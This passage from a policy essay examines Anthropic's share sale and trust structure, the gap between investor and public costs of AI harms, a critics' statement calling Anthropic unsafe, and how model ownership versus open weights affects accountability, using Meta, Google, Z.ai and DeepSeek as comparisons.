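The sale went ahead about five weeks after Levine's letter, and the shares rose on their first day. Sceptical investors had little leverage, because a pension fund's threat not to buy is weak when so many others want the shares.

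Anthropic's trust is supposed to protect the company's mission when investors and executives might not. A paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School examines guardians of this kind. In its article on the paper, Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians the power to override investors. One of these arrangements failed spectacularly, another broke down once, and the third is Anthropic's. Fortune also reports that former members of OpenAI's board testified this year that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had misled them. Directors who can dismiss a chief executive can't use that power well if he controls what they know.

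### Harms that investors do not pay for

About 30% of Anthropic's 240,000-word filing is about risks, including catastrophe, lost jobs and rogue agents. Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, points out that the filing presents these harms as possible costs to Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company also lists its own safety views as a risk, because they might provoke "political backlash".

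The gap between investors' interests and the public's comes from the share of the damage that a company would have to pay for:

expected cost to shareholders = chance of harm × size of harm × share the company pays

In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the courts would make its developer pay 5% of that. The expected cost is $1 billion to society but only $50 million to shareholders, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. An investor could read an honest account of this risk and sensibly decide to ignore it.

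Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing the harm its products could do to people other than investors. It would cover, for example, the loss of skills among workers who rely on AI, which he says the prospectus doesn't mention. His argument does not depend on the examples that were not Anthropic's doing, such as a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people and the Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. Securities law would not require such a statement unless those harms were likely to affect investors, and publishing the weights would not produce one either.

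### The November statement on Anthropic

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, from an unusually mixed group of critics. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

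The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

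*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's supporting charges that Anthropic pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Outsiders could not have learned about these plans, promises and political activities from Claude's weights. The statement does not mention weights or closed access. Its signatories distrust Anthropic because they think the company's actions contradict its reputation, and Wolf and Verdon could presumably have added a complaint about closed models if the whole group had agreed with it.

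The charge about investors also shows how securities law can help people it wasn't written to protect. Mowshowitz found in the share filing that self-improving AI was the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic had a strong legal reason to be candid with investors about this, and its critics could read the same filing.

Anthropic had already given partial answers to two of the charges. On pausing, Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it. On lobbying, Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, had defended a leaked draft bill in October. He said the bill put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. In *Anthropic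 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Cimino addressed details and missed the central objection.

The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Axios reports that in Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a safety bill with independent tests every six months, public reports on the results and lawsuits by the state's attorney general, while OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that only wanted weak rules would not have backed the stricter version, but Anthropic might still have calculated that strict rules would burden its smaller competitors more.

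The statement had no obvious effect on the share sale. Many investors may have disagreed with it, and others may have agreed but still expected the company to make money. The critics needed someone with power over Anthropic to act on their complaint, but its new shareholders had little reason to do so.

### What ownership explains and what access explains

Comparing Google and Meta helps separate the effects of shareholder incentives from those of closed access. Both are listed companies that earn most of their revenue from advertising, but Google kept its Gemini models closed while Meta released Llama's weights. Before their releases, both tested many private variants on LMArena, where they could withhold the scores they didn't like. Shared commercial pressure explains this better than access does. But once Meta had released Maverick, LMArena could run the model itself and show how far it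 fell short of the version Meta had advertised.

Z.ai and DeepSeek are both Chinese developers that publish weights, but only Z.ai has public shareholders. Outsiders found weak safeguards in one company's model and political censorship in the other's, and neither company is known to have given them a proper explanation. Listing shares doesn't seem to have made Z.ai more willing to answer critics who weren't investors, though Chinese politics may affect both companies more than their ownership does.

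A company's ownership and business model therefore explain much about which models it releases, on what terms, and what it is tempted to exaggerate. They also determine whether it must answer to investors. Access affects how easily outsiders can disprove a false claim about a model and whether they can fix the model themselves. The counterargument is right that publishing weights does not remove the motive to mislead, as Meta showed with Llama 4. But access still matters, because a developer with the same motive and closed weights would have been harder to catch.
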